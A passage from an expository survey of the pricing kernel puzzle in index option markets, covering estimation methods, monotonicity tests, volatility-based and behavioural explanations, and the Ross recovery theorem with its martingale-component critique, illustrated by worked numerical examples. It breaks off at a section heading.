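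He also considered whether past returns might misrepresent what investors believed. Investors may fear a crash that the sample does not contain, which economists call a peso problem. But for four years after October 1987 the sample did contain a crash, and the estimates were still slightly negative. Estimates from two-year and ten-year windows also had almost the same shape, although these windows give the crash very different weights. A likely reason, based on the formula, is that adding a small chance of a crash to the historical distribution shrinks the density of every ordinary return by the same proportion, which leaves $Q'/Q$ unchanged there. Fear of a crash would alter the estimates near a wealth of 1 only if investors also viewed ordinary months differently, for example by expecting higher returns in them.

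Jackwerth rejected several other explanations. The S&P 500 is an imperfect measure of total wealth, but there is no obvious reason why it would have become a worse one in October 1987. The cost of hedging might inflate the prices of put options that pay only after a steep fall (a put pays the amount by which the index ends below the strike). But dropping the puts with the lowest strikes barely changed the peak and right side of the risk-neutral density, the parts that produce the negative estimates. He concluded, largely by elimination, that puts with strikes below the current index were overpriced. Funds that no longer trusted other ways of insuring their portfolios might have bid up the prices of these puts.

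If so, selling puts should have been profitable. Jackwerth simulated a trader who starts each month with $100 as collateral, sells as many puts as the margin rules allow, at strikes 2.5 to 10 percent below the index, and closes the position a month later. He drew the monthly returns at random from those of October 1988 to December 1995. No crash occurred in those years, so he added artificial ones, in which the market lost an extra 20 percent in a month. After an adjustment for market risk, selling puts at any of the strikes beat holding the market as long as crashes came no more than once every eight years. Trading costs reduced the gain by 3 to 4 percentage points a year.

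The simulation is weaker evidence of mispricing than it looks, because it compares option prices with past returns, just as the risk-aversion estimates do. A seller of insurance looks overpaid whenever buyers fear worse disasters than the simulation contains, whether or not their fears are reasonable. The seller can also lose everything if several crashes happen close together.

### Other estimates and other shapes

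Two other papers usually share credit for discovering the pricing kernel puzzle, the finding that the estimated kernel rises over some range of returns. Aït-Sahalia and Lo (2000) used options from 1993 and half-year returns. Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth report that the kernel in that paper appears higher at an index level of 435 than at 400, with error bands that barely overlap. But its evidence for risk-seeking is doubtful, because a kernel cannot rise where risk aversion is positive. Bliss and Panigirtzoglou (2001), in *Option-Implied Risk Aversion Estimates*, describe Aït-Sahalia and Lo's risk-aversion estimates as roughly U-shaped, between 0 and 60, and Jackwerth also noted that they included no negative values.

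Rosenberg and Engle (2002) estimated physical probabilities with a GARCH model in which falls in the market raise volatility more than rises do. They then fitted a formula for the kernel to S&P 500 option prices from 1991 to 1995. A formula that only allowed the kernel to fall left large pricing errors. A more flexible formula fitted much better, and its kernel rose over part of the range by more than two standard deviations.

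The early estimates mostly had a hump, with the kernel falling, rising around a return of zero, and falling again. Later estimates often have other shapes. Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth show a hump in 1993, a U in 1999, and a W in 2004 and 2013. Much of the variety comes from the right-hand end of the kernel, where economists have to guess the price of calls with very high strikes if none are trading. When such calls trade, the kernel rises there, which turns a hump into a W. U shapes are more common in turbulent periods and W shapes in calm ones. Studies of the German DAX and the British FTSE 100 have mostly found rising stretches too.

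Taken literally, a U-shaped kernel means investors pay extra for dollars that arrive after the market has risen sharply. Researchers can test this with the returns on calls, without estimating any densities. A call pays only when the market is up. If dollars are worth least then, calls must earn more on average than the index, and those with higher strikes must earn more still. Coval and Shumway (2001) found that calls generally earned more than the index, but later researchers could not confirm this with newer data. Bakshi, Madan and Panayotov (2010) found that average returns on S&P 500 calls with high strikes were negative and fell as the strike rose, as a U shape implies. But option returns are very noisy, and Broadie, Chernov and Johannes (2009) warned that raw returns cannot even rule out the Black–Scholes model, in which the kernel falls throughout.

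### Testing whether the kernel really rises

An estimated kernel can wiggle upwards by chance, and error bands drawn around each point do not test whether the whole curve falls. Beare and Schmidt (2011), in *An empirical test of pricing kernel monotonicity*, designed a test that does. It works with cumulative probabilities, meaning the probability that the market ends at a given level or lower. Suppose the market will be worth 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2, each with a physical probability of one third, and the interest rate is zero:

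| Market wealth | State price | Kernel | Physical probability of this or less | Risk-neutral probability of this or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 33% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 67% | 70% |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it, starting from zero, and joining the points gives a curve whose slope in each segment is the kernel in that state. If the kernel falls throughout, the curve gets flatter as it rises, so it is concave. In this market the last segment is steeper than the middle one, so the curve lies below a straight line from the point for 0.8 to the point for 1.2. At the point for 1.0, the line is at 72.5 percent and the curve is at 70 percent.

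Beare and Schmidt measured this sag by its area and by its greatest depth, and calculated how large each could be by chance if the kernel were flat. A flat kernel is the hardest non-rising kernel to distinguish from a rising one, so the test is conservative. They also rescaled past returns to match the volatility forecast for each date. They ran the test on S&P 500 options in 128 months between 1997 and 2009, at the 5 percent significance level. Chance alone should produce at most about six rejections. The area measure rejected a non-rising kernel in about 20 months (16 percent), and the depth measure did so in about 38 (30 percent). From 2005 to 2009, the depth measure rejected it in half the months. Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth, citing a later version of the paper, put the rejection rate at about half for the whole of 1997 to 2009. Beare and Schmidt (2016), in *An Empirical Test of Pricing Kernel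 Monotonicity (replication data)*, used 17 years of data and again reported significant violations in a substantial proportion of months.

A month without a rejection may still have had a rising kernel that the test was too weak to detect. Results for the DAX depend on the test. Golubev, Härdle and Timofeev (2014) looked at the summers of 2000, 2002 and 2004 and rejected a falling kernel only in 2002, at the 10 percent level. Härdle, Grith and Mihoci (2014) allowed the kernel to jump at one point and used international samples of 20 stocks each. They rejected a falling kernel in about four cases out of five.

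Leisen (2014) simulated markets in which the investor has power utility, so that the true kernel always falls, and then estimated the kernel as an economist would. The estimates often rose over some range. The problem was worst when the physical density came from only 48 monthly returns, or four years of data, and a GARCH model reduced it considerably. Averaging over many months, as Jackwerth did, removes less of this noise than averaging independent estimates would, because each month's window shares 47 of its 48 returns with the next. Leisen's simulations cast doubt on any single estimated hump, but they do not explain how often a test that allows for sampling error rejects a falling kernel.

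### Why nobody would hold the market at these prices

If the kernel does rise, the obvious interpretation is that the representative investor seeks risk over that range. In the three-state market, she would have a risk aversion of −1 between 1.0 and 1.2. But like the risk-seeker in the bust-and-boom market, she would not choose to hold the market portfolio.

A further difficulty arises whatever the investor's attitude to risk. In the three-state market, a claim on the market costs 0.8 × 0.45 + 1.0 × 0.25 + 1.2 × 0.30, or 0.97. It pays 1.00 on average, so investors earn a positive premium for holding it. Suppose a second claim pays the same as the market, except that it pays 1.2 when the market is worth 1.0, and 1.0 when the market is worth 1.2. The three states are equally likely, so the second claim has the same chances of paying 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 as the market does. It costs only 0.96, because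 it pays the larger sum in the cheaper state. Anyone who cares only about how much money she ends up with, and how likely each amount is, would buy the second claim instead of the market. That includes an investor who loves risk, so a taste for risk cannot explain why anybody holds the market at these prices.

Dybvig showed in 1988 that such a cheaper copy exists whenever the kernel rises somewhere, provided that the states are equally likely or that returns vary continuously. If the states have unequal probabilities, an exact copy may not exist. Beare (2023), in *Optimal measure preserving derivatives revisited*, proved a version that needs neither condition: the kernel rises somewhere if and only if some payoff costs less than the market and every risk-averse investor likes it at least as much. To build such a payoff, an investor moves a little money from a state where the market is high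 and a dollar costs more to one where the market is lower and a dollar costs less, keeping the average payoff the same. In the three-state market, she could take 1.1 in each of the upper two states, which makes the payoffs less spread out and lowers their cost to 0.965. Beare also calculated the cheapest copy of the market from Jackwerth's densities for 15 April 1992, and its payoffs differ from the market's because the kernel rises around the middle.

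The theorem assumes that investors can trade claims on every state at no cost. Real options exist only at certain strikes, in limited quantities, and buyers pay more than sellers receive. Beare, Seo and Zheng (2024), in *Stochastic arbitrage with market index options*, looked under these constraints for dominating portfolios, which every risk-averse investor would prefer to the market if the assumed distribution of returns were correct. They used S&P 500 options from 2004 to 2021 with strikes from 10 percent below the index to 5 percent above it. When they assumed symmetric returns, they found many dominating portfolios, but these did very badly in practice because the symmetric distribution overstated the probability of moderate losses and understated that of moderate gains. When they allowed returns to be skewed, they found very few, and the ones they chose performed much like the market.

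Constantinides, Czerwonko, Jackwerth and Perrakis (2011) had more success. They looked for options on S&P 500 futures whose prices were too high or too low to fit any falling kernel, and found that, for every risk-averse investor, trading these options was better than holding only shares and bonds. A real opportunity like this might last for a while, but as Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth point out, it is hard to believe that investors have left one unexploited since 1987.

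### Fixing the preference instead of the belief

An economist can instead assume a utility function and work out what investors must believe. Bliss and Panigirtzoglou did this because they doubted that the physical distribution stays the same for years while the risk-neutral one visibly changes from month to month. They used S&P 500 options expiring between 1983 and 2001 and FTSE 100 options expiring between 1992 and 2001. For each date, they multiplied the risk-neutral density by $W^\gamma$, the reciprocal of marginal utility under power utility, and rescaled it to integrate to one. The result is the belief that would make an investor with that $\gamma$ willing to pay the observed prices.

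Bliss and Panigirtzoglou chose $\gamma$ by assuming rational expectations and finding the value that made these beliefs the best forecasts. If a series of forecast distributions is correct, the market should end below the forecast's tenth percentile a tenth of the time, below its median half the time, and so on. They recorded the percentile at which each outcome fell and tested whether the percentiles were evenly spread and independent. The unadjusted risk-neutral densities failed this test in every case except the FTSE 100 at one week. With the best-fitting $\gamma$, the adjusted densities passed at three and four weeks in both markets, though not at two weeks.

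At four weeks, the estimated risk aversion was 4.05 for the FTSE 100 and 4.08 for the S&P 500. Across horizons from one to six weeks, it ranged from about 2 to 9.5. An exponential utility function gave similar averages and slightly better forecasts. These are ordinary values that imply neither risk-seeking nor the extreme risk aversion that the equity premium seemed to require.

However, Bliss and Panigirtzoglou could not have found risk-seeking around the middle of the distribution, even if it was in their data, because power utility has the same relative risk aversion at every level of wealth. In the three-state market, an economist who assumes log utility will infer from the prices that investors believe the probabilities are 37, 26 and 37 percent. Dividing the state prices by those beliefs gives a kernel of 1.21, 0.97 and 0.81, which falls from each state to the next. If investors in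 fact believed that each state had a chance of one third, the kernel rose from the second state to the third, and her method hid the rise by misestimating their beliefs. Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth make the same criticism of Bliss and Panigirtzoglou.

The forecasting test should catch a badly wrong utility function, because it would lead to bad forecasts. But with 108 four-week outcomes for one index and 183 for the other, the test would miss moderate errors. There are also signs that a single $\gamma$ does not fit the data. When Bliss and Panigirtzoglou split the S&P 500 data by volatility, the four-week estimate was 2.3 in the volatile half and 6.9 in the calm half. One would expect investors' caution to increase in volatile periods, if it changed at all.

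A fairer comparison lets the kernel rise if that improves the forecasts. In a 2016 paper, Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth fitted two kernels to S&P 500 options from 1987 to 2015, one that had to fall throughout and one that could take other shapes. They judged both by how evenly the actual returns were spread across the forecast percentiles, which avoided estimating a physical density from past returns. The free kernel did better by more than chance would explain, and it rose over part of its range. Linn, Shive and Shumway, using a related method, found a rising kernel for the FTSE 100 but not for the S&P 500.

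## Whether the anomaly lies in the investors or in the estimate

Few economists take a rising kernel as proof that investors seek risk. Even those who keep finding one in the data look for another explanation. They disagree about whether the kernel really rises and, if it does, about what the simple representative-investor model leaves out.

### Option prices look forward and return histories look back

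Traders know whether the coming month looks calm or dangerous, but an economist can't learn this from a histogram of the last four years of returns. In *Does the Pricing Kernel Anomaly Reflect Forward Looking Beliefs?*, Sala attributes puzzles across a large literature to this mismatch in information.

Dividing state prices by historical frequencies can distort the estimated pricing kernel when investors' current expectations differ from those frequencies. Suppose investors are indifferent to risk and the interest rate is zero, so the true kernel is 1 everywhere. Historically, the market has ended the month low, in the middle or high 20, 60 and 20 percent of the time. If investors correctly expect a calm month, with probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 percent, the state prices are 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. An economist who divides these prices by the historical frequencies gets a hump-shaped kernel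 of 0.50, 1.33 and 0.50. If investors instead expect a turbulent month, with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent, she gets a U-shaped kernel of 1.50, 0.67 and 1.50.

Jackwerth tried to correct for this by rescaling past returns to the volatility of the risk-neutral density, but that density is usually too wide. *The Pricing Kernel Puzzle in Forward Looking Data* (Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth, 2017) reports an average risk-neutral volatility of 18.6 percent a year for 1988 to 2015, while returns had a volatility of 15.5 percent. Statistical forecasts of volatility can also be wrong. *Structural Breaks in the Variance Process and the Pricing Kernel Puzzle* (Sichert, 2018) argues that the humps are spurious and disappear once the model allows for sudden, lasting shifts in volatility, though the U shape remains.

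Linn, Shive and Shumway (2018), in *Pricing Kernel Monotonicity and Conditional Information*, proposed an estimator that doesn't need a density of past returns. It starts with a candidate kernel $m$, which is assumed to be the same every month. Dividing a month's risk-neutral density $q_t$ by $m$ gives the physical density that the candidate implies. The economist then looks up the percentile of the return $R_t$ that actually followed:

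$$u_t = \int_0^{R_t} \frac{q_t(x)}{m(x)}\,dx$$

If the candidate is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Bliss and Panigirtzoglou's test. Their average should be 1/2, the average of their squares 1/3, the average of their cubes 1/4, and so on. A candidate that is too flat leaves too much probability on losses, so actual returns fall in the upper percentiles too often. Linn and colleagues used a flexible curve for $m$ that could rise or fall, and adjusted it until the averages were as close as possible to these values.

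In simulations, the new estimator did better than existing ones. Linn and colleagues then applied it to S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2014 and FTSE 100 options from 2002 to 2014. They concluded that the puzzle comes from flaws in earlier estimators and has no behavioural or economic cause.

Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth, whose own forward-looking method finds a rising kernel, traced the disagreement to two choices. First, Linn and colleagues did not make the physical densities integrate to one, so the probabilities of all possible returns could add up to 0.9 or 1.1, and a "percentile" could exceed 1. Second, they fitted many kernels, each to a different number of averages, and chose one using a different measure of evenness.

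Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth copied two choices from earlier work, using densities that did not integrate to one and more than one measure of fit. A pricing kernel forced to fall then fit better than one free to take any shape. This result is suspicious because the free kernel can also take a falling shape, so it should never fit worse. When they made the densities integrate to one, the free kernel fit better and the pricing kernel puzzle returned. The puzzle also returned when they left the densities alone but used a single measure of fit throughout.

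Their own comparison of free and falling kernels covered 333 months. One measure was the probability density each kernel assigned to the returns that occurred. If the true kernel were flat, a gap as large as the one they found would arise about 2 percent of the time. A measure based on the first four moments of the percentiles also gave 2 percent. Both figures were 1 percent over nearly the same period that Linn and colleagues had studied. Two other measures did not reject a falling kernel, with probabilities of 34 and 98 percent. The 98 percent came from the test Bliss and Panigirtzoglou had relied on, which has little power to detect errors beyond those in the mean and variance.

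Making the densities integrate to one does not always bring the puzzle back. *Characterizing the Conditional Pricing Kernel* (Kim, 2026) added that requirement to the method of Linn and colleagues, and also required the kernel to price shares and riskless debt correctly. The resulting kernel still fell throughout. Kim objects that Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth divided each month's density by its total, so the ratio of the two densities may no longer equal the kernel they estimated. Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth acknowledge that this rescales their kernel by a different factor each month. Kim's kernel is also less flexible than theirs, because it is a quadratic and cannot trace out a W. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters most. *Pricing Kernel (Non)Monotonicity and conditional information* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used another variant of the percentile method and also obtained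 a shape that looks compatible with theory.

### A variable the estimate leaves out

These estimates treat the kernel as a function of the market's return and nothing else. But a dollar may be worth more to investors when the market has become volatile, even if it ends the month at the same level, because volatility may be a sign of more trouble ahead. In the following example, the kernels are given up to scale:

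| | Low return | Middle return | High return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel if the market is calm | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Kernel if the market is volatile | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Chance that it is volatile, given the return | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Average kernel | 1.84 | 0.97 | 1.18 |

The kernels for calm and volatile markets both fall as returns rise, as they should for risk-averse investors. An economist who observes only returns sees the average of the two, weighted by how likely each level of volatility is at that return. After a middling return the market is probably calm, so the average is 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.97. After a high return it is probably volatile, and the average is 0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 1.18, so the estimated kernel rises even though no investor seeks risk.

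These investors also have a reason to hold the market instead of the cheaper claim with the same probability of each payoff. The cheaper claim pays less than the market after high returns, when the market is likely to be volatile and these investors value money more.

Chabi-Yo, Garcia and Renault proposed a general version of this explanation, in which the economy or investors' preferences switch between regimes. Within each regime the kernel falls as returns rise, but an estimate that ignores the regimes can slope upward. In the option-pricing model of Christoffersen, Heston and Jacobs (2013), investors pay extra for dollars that arrive when volatility is high. Large moves in either direction raise volatility, so the kernel is U-shaped in returns. *The Pricing Kernel in Options* (Heston, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) extends this to a wider class of kernels that depend on volatility and on the path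 the market has taken.

The explanation depends on when investors learn about volatility. In the table, the volatile kernel is higher at every return, which is possible only if nobody knows at the start of the month how volatile the market will become. If everyone knew, the kernel for each type of month would have to average to the price of a riskless dollar. At the same interest rate, that price would be the same for both, but a kernel that never drops below 1.3 cannot have the same average as one that never exceeds 1.2.

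Even so, an economist who pools calm and volatile months can find a rise in the kernel when investors know the volatility in advance. Suppose that calm months end low, middle or high with probabilities of 5, 90 and 5 percent, and that the kernel for these outcomes is 3.60, 0.87 and 0.74. In volatile months, the probabilities are 40, 20 and 40 percent, and the kernel is 1.05, 1.00 and 0.95. Both kernels fall from low to high, and both average 1 when weighted by probability. With equal numbers of each kind of month, the pooled kernel is 1.33, 0.89 and 0.93, which rises from the middle outcome to the high one.

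Song and Xiu (2016) tested this possibility by grouping dates by the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by S&P 500 option prices. They found a U-shaped kernel when they ignored the VIX, but a falling one both when the VIX was high and when it was low.

There is also evidence against the idea that investors pay for dollars that arrive in volatile times. *Volatility and the Pricing Kernel* (Schreindorfer and Sichert, 2023) cites work by Dew-Becker and colleagues, who found that investors pay no premium to insure against news of higher future volatility. Berger and colleagues found that economic contractions do not follow such news. If a rise in expected volatility does not make investors worse off, it is hard to see why it would make a dollar more valuable to them.

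### Losses in calm and volatile markets

Schreindorfer and Sichert estimated how the kernel changes with volatility that investors can forecast. They used S&P 500 options and returns on 7,556 trading days from 1990 to 2019. Their kernel $M$ depends on the gross market return $R$ over the next 30 days and on its forecast volatility $\sigma_t$:

$$\ln M = \delta_t + c_1\,\frac{\ln R}{\sigma_t^{\,b}} + c_2\left(\frac{\ln R}{\sigma_t^{\,b}}\right)^2$$

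They set $\delta_t$ each day so that the physical density integrates to one, and chose the other parameters to make the actual returns as probable as possible. If $b$ is 0, volatility has no effect on the kernel's shape. If $b$ is 1, the kernel depends on the size of the return relative to its volatility. The estimate of $b$ was 0.98, significantly different from zero.

At a monthly loss of 10 percent, the kernel was 3.68 when volatility was at its 10th percentile and 1.32 at its 90th. Investors in calm markets therefore paid much more, relative to the odds, for a dollar that would arrive after such a loss than investors in volatile markets did. Put options showed the same pattern. A put with a strike 10 percent below the index had an expected return of −96 percent in calm markets and −70 percent in volatile ones, and actual returns averaged close to these figures.

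This is a problem for two of the models that economists built to explain the equity premium. If the kernel and the market return are jointly lognormal, the slope of the log kernel against the log return is

$$\rho\,\frac{\sigma_m}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\rho$ is their correlation, $\sigma_m$ is the volatility of the log kernel and $\sigma_R$ that of the log return. When the market becomes more volatile, the kernel becomes flatter unless $\sigma_m$ rises too. In Campbell and Cochrane's habit model, volatile markets coincide with bad times, when risk aversion is highest. $\sigma_m$ then rises by more than $\sigma_R$, so losses should hurt more in volatile markets. In Bansal and Yaron's long-run-risk model the two rise together, and a given loss should hurt equally in both.

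In the 2023 draft, Schreindorfer and Sichert found that a disaster model by Gabaix fitted better because its share volatility changes independently of the kernel. The work was published in 2025 as *Conditional Risk and the Pricing Kernel*. According to a summary by the Swedish House of Finance, the published estimates still make a 10 percent fall about three times as painful in a calm market. But the paper now concludes that none of the models it examined comes close to matching the data. The draft also linked its findings to a weak relationship between volatility and expected returns, while the published paper reports a strong one, in which a one-standard-deviation rise in volatility adds 3.8 percentage points a year to expected returns.

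In the draft, the main finding held after an adjustment for trading volume, open interest and bid-ask spreads in the options market, and in data from 2005 to 2019 alone. A harder objection is that severe crashes from calm markets are rare, and the sample begins after the one in October 1987. Suppose that a put with a strike 10 percent below the index costs 0.1 percent of the index, and that 90 months, a quarter of the thirty-year sample, were calm. A single calm month that ended in a 20 percent fall would pay a hundred times the put's price and lift the average return from −96 percent to about +15 percent. Investors may have feared such a month without unusually disliking losses in calm markets.

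Kim estimated a kernel that can vary with economic conditions, using monthly data from 1996 to 2020. Of twelve candidate variables, such as investor sentiment and industrial production, the most informative pair was the VIX and the term spread (the gap between ten-year and two-year Treasury yields). The kernel at negative returns was lower when the VIX was high. During the crises of 2008 and 2020, it was below 1 even at a monthly loss of 10 percent, so the price investors paid for a dollar to be received after such a loss was less than the probability of the loss. In the 10 percent of months with the highest VIX, nearly all of the equity premium was compensation for losses of more than about 20 percent.

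Kim's kernel varies less with volatility than Schreindorfer and Sichert's. Schreindorfer and Sichert attribute this to Kim's assumption that the kernel's coefficients change in proportion to the VIX. When they imposed a similar assumption on their own data, the kernel at a 10 percent loss ranged only from 1.88 to 1.43, and the model fitted significantly worse.

Neither paper confirms that the puzzle disappears once an economist accounts for volatility. Kim averaged the changing kernel over time and could not reject a falling shape for monthly returns up to 8 percent, a little under two standard deviations. At higher returns, the kernel rose significantly. The same happened with most of the other pairs of variables, and in some individual months the kernel had a clear U shape. Schreindorfer and Sichert say that their estimates are also consistent with a rising kernel. With their coefficients,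 −0.067 for $c_1$ and 0.100 for $c_2$, the kernel is lowest at a gain of about a third of a standard deviation and rises from there, in both calm and volatile markets. This is weak evidence about gains, because a quadratic that curves enough to fit large losses has to turn upwards somewhere.

### Overweighted odds and dealers with limited capacity

Investors might instead give rare outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify. As Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth describe, Polkovnichenko and Zhao (2013) used this idea to explain the U shape. Suppose an investor with log utility will have wealth of 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1, with odds of 5, 90 and 5 percent, but acts as if the odds were 8, 84 and 8 percent. Her marginal utility falls as wealth rises, yet the kernel an economist would estimate from the true odds is proportional to 1.78, 0.93 and 1.45. Overweighting would also fit the finding that losses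 seem to hurt more in calm markets, since a 10 percent fall is much rarer there. If an investor overestimates how often the market does very well or very badly, she can be content to hold it. But if she knows the odds and merely gives extra weight to the best and worst payoffs she might receive, she should still prefer a cheaper claim with the same chances of each payoff, so this kind of overweighting doesn't explain why she holds the market.

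Option prices may also reflect the position of the dealers who sell them. A dealer who has sold a put can offset small market moves by trading shares, but not sudden jumps or changes in volatility. Bollen and Whaley (2004) found that the prices of index options, especially puts, moved with buying pressure. Gârleanu, Pedersen and Poteshman (2009) modelled dealers who charge more as their unhedged risk grows, and showed that customer demand helps explain why index options are expensive. If dealers set the prices, the estimated kernel partly measures how much more risk they can bear, and the representative investor's marginal utility may fall as theory predicts. This account explains expensive puts more easily than expensive calls with high strikes, because customers mostly want protection against falls. Schreindorfer and Sichert's adjustment for volume and bid-ask spreads suggests that the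 account does not explain why the kernel changes with volatility, although these are only rough measures of dealers' capacity.

### Longer horizons and large gains

The puzzle appears mainly at short horizons. When Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth repeated their test with two-month and three-month returns, they could no longer reject a falling kernel by their strictest standard. They suggest this is because risk-neutral densities look closer to lognormal at longer horizons. The test also had fewer returns to use, with 164 at two months and 95 at three months, compared with 333 at one month. Driessen, Koëter and Wilms combined options of several maturities to separate the pricing of the first month from that of later ones. They found a U-shaped kernel for the first month and a falling one for the period after it. A lasting taste for risk would not easily explain a rise that disappears after the first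 month.

Forward-looking estimates broadly agree that the kernel is high after large losses and falls towards the middle of the range. They disagree somewhat about the middle, where Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth find extra bumps, and much more about large gains. The largest monthly gain in their sample was about 11 percent, so the right-hand end of any estimated kernel depends on a few months and on the type of curve the economist chose.

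Kim used the estimated kernels to price options that they had not been fitted to. The kernel that always falls could not account for the low returns on calls with high strikes. The kernel that varies with the VIX and the term spread could, and Kim attributes this to the months in which it rises. Neither kernel could explain the returns on puts. Given the result for calls, the rise at large gains is probably more than an artefact of the estimate, but we cannot tell from option prices and returns alone whether it comes from a fear of volatility, from overweighted probabilities or from dealers who charge more for risk they cannot hedge.

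## The Ross recovery theorem: beliefs and preferences from prices alone

To separate beliefs from preferences, economists have had to supplement prices with other information or assumptions, such as past returns, surveys or an assumed utility function. Ross (2015) proved in *The Recovery Theorem* that prices are enough under certain conditions. An economist who knew the state prices for every state the economy might be in, not just its current one, could calculate the pricing kernel and investors' probabilities. Ross hoped to use this result to find out how likely investors think a market crash is.

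Critics soon pointed out that the theorem depends mainly on one of its conditions, which rules out shocks that permanently change how much people consume. When that condition is false, the calculation still gives a single answer, but that answer can be badly wrong.

### A price for every move between states

The markets in the earlier examples lasted one period. Suppose instead that the economy moves from state to state every year. Let $q_{ij}$ be the price, in state $i$, of a dollar paid next year only if the economy is then in state $j$. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and let $m_{ij} = q_{ij}/p_{ij}$ be the pricing kernel.

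Ross assumes that there are finitely many states, and that the economy can get from any of them to any other, perhaps in several steps. He also assumes that the price of each move is the same whatever the date. Finally, the kernel must have the form

$$m_{ij} = \delta\,\frac{u_j}{u_i}$$

where $\delta$ is a constant and each state has its own positive number $u$. Ross calls such a kernel transition independent. The simplest interpretation is that $\delta$ measures the representative investor's impatience and $u_i$ is her marginal utility in state $i$. A dollar is then worth the same to her in every bust, no matter what happened before it.

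With $n$ states, the economist has $n^2$ prices. She must infer $n(n-1)$ probabilities, because the probabilities of the moves from each state add up to one. She must also infer $n-1$ relative marginal utilities and $\delta$, for a total of $n^2$ unknowns. Without the restriction, the kernel alone would have $n^2$ unknowns.

Here is an example with two states:

| State now | Price of a dollar in a bust next year | Price of a dollar in a boom next year | Riskless rate |
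|---|---|---|---|
| Bust | 0.768 | 0.160 | 7.8% |
| Boom | 0.1152 | 0.864 | 2.1% |

Let $x$ be the value of a dollar in a bust relative to its value in a boom. Under Ross's restriction, a bust continues with probability $0.768/\delta$ and gives way to a boom with probability $0.160x/\delta$. These add up to one, so $\delta = 0.768 + 0.160x$. The same reasoning for a boom gives $\delta = 0.864 + 0.1152/x$. Setting the two expressions equal gives

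$$x^2 - 0.6x - 0.72 = 0$$

which has the solutions 1.2 and −0.6. Marginal utility cannot be negative, so a dollar is worth 1.2 times as much in a bust, and $\delta$ is 0.96. It follows that a bust has an 80 percent chance of lasting another year and a boom has a 90 percent chance.

The calculation works because preferences cancel when the economy goes from boom to bust and back. The value of a dollar rises by a factor of 1.2 on the way to bust and falls by the same factor on the return, so the product of the prices for the two transitions depends only on the probabilities and on $\delta$.

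For any number of states, write $z_i = 1/u_i$. The requirement that probabilities add up to one becomes

$$\sum_j q_{ij}\,z_j = \delta z_i$$

The vector $z$ is an eigenvector of the price matrix, and $\delta$ is its eigenvalue. A matrix can have many eigenvectors, just as the quadratic had two solutions. But by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices with no negative entries, only one eigenvector has all positive entries, apart from rescaling. That eigenvector gives the marginal utilities, and the probabilities are $p_{ij} = q_{ij}z_j/(\delta z_i)$.

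Much of the information in the example comes from the riskless rates. The rate is higher in a bust because the investor would like to borrow against the economic recovery. If the rate were the same in busts and booms, the equations would give $x = 1$. Ross proves that, in general, if the riskless rate is the same in every state, the recovered investor is indifferent to risk. He concedes that this may seem strange, since it is easy to write down economies with a constant interest rate and risk-averse investors. He attributes the result to the assumption that there are finitely many states, which the economy keeps revisiting.

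### Ross's estimates for April 2011

Option prices directly give only one row of the matrix. If the S&P 500 stands at 1,000, an economist can work out the state prices starting from 1,000, but not those that would apply if it stood at 900. Ross fills in the other rows using options with longer maturities. Suppose a dollar will be paid in six months only if the index is then at a certain level. Its price today is a sum over all the levels the index might be at after three months. Each term is the price of reaching that intermediate level multiplied by the price of moving from there to the final one. Ross assumes that the price of a given move does not change over time, so prices at enough maturities determine the whole matrix.

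Ross applied this method to S&P 500 options on 27 April 2011, treating the index as having eleven possible levels. The recovered kernel fell as the index rose, as it should for a risk-averse investor. The recovered expected return was about 6 percent a year, compared with an average of about 10 percent from 1960 to 2010. The recovered probability of a fall of more than 32 percent within six months was 1.2 percent, fifteen times the estimate from past returns.

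Ross presented these numbers as an illustration, and they have obvious problems. His state prices implied a three-year interest rate of 7.9 percent, far above the actual one. The recovered $\delta$ was slightly below one with monthly data but slightly above one with quarterly data, which would mean that investors preferred to wait for their money.

### The martingale component

Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2015) show in *Misspecified Recovery* that the same prices allow many other answers. The price for each move is its probability times its kernel, so multiplying the true probability by a positive number $h_{ij}$ and dividing the kernel by the same number leaves the price unchanged. These numbers must be chosen so that the new probabilities from each state still add up to one.

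To see which of these answers Ross's method selects, we need the idea of a martingale. This is a quantity that can rise or fall but whose expected future value always equals its present value, like the wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Borovička and colleagues split the true kernel into three factors:

$$m_{ij} = \delta\,\frac{u_j}{u_i}\,h_{ij}, \qquad h_{ij} = \frac{\hat p_{ij}}{p_{ij}}$$

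Here $\delta$ and $u$ come from the Perron–Frobenius calculation, $\hat p_{ij}$ is the probability it recovers, and $p_{ij}$ is the true probability. To price a payment many years away, an economist multiplies the yearly kernels together. The $\delta$s compound into steady discounting, and the ratios of $u$ cancel to leave a single ratio comparing the last state with the first. The $h$s do not cancel. Their running product is a martingale, which Borovička and colleagues call the martingale component of the kernel, and it contains the permanent changes in the value of a dollar.

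Permanent shocks produce such changes. If consumption falls by 5 percent and nobody expects it to return to its old path, a dollar becomes more valuable at every future date. A marginal utility that depends only on the current state cannot reflect such losses as they accumulate.

Ross's restriction amounts to assuming that $h_{ij}$ is one for every move. If this is true, the method recovers the true probabilities. QuantEcon's *Misspecified recovery* confirms this in a three-state economy where consumption fluctuates around a steadily rising trend, so every recession is temporary. If the assumption is false, the method puts the martingale component into the probabilities, and the economist mistakes a fear of lasting losses for a belief that they are likely.

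Ross's theorem does not require investors' beliefs to be correct. If their beliefs are wrong, $p_{ij}$ is their subjective probability, and the method recovers it only if the kernel has no martingale component relative to those beliefs.

### An economy in which recovery fails

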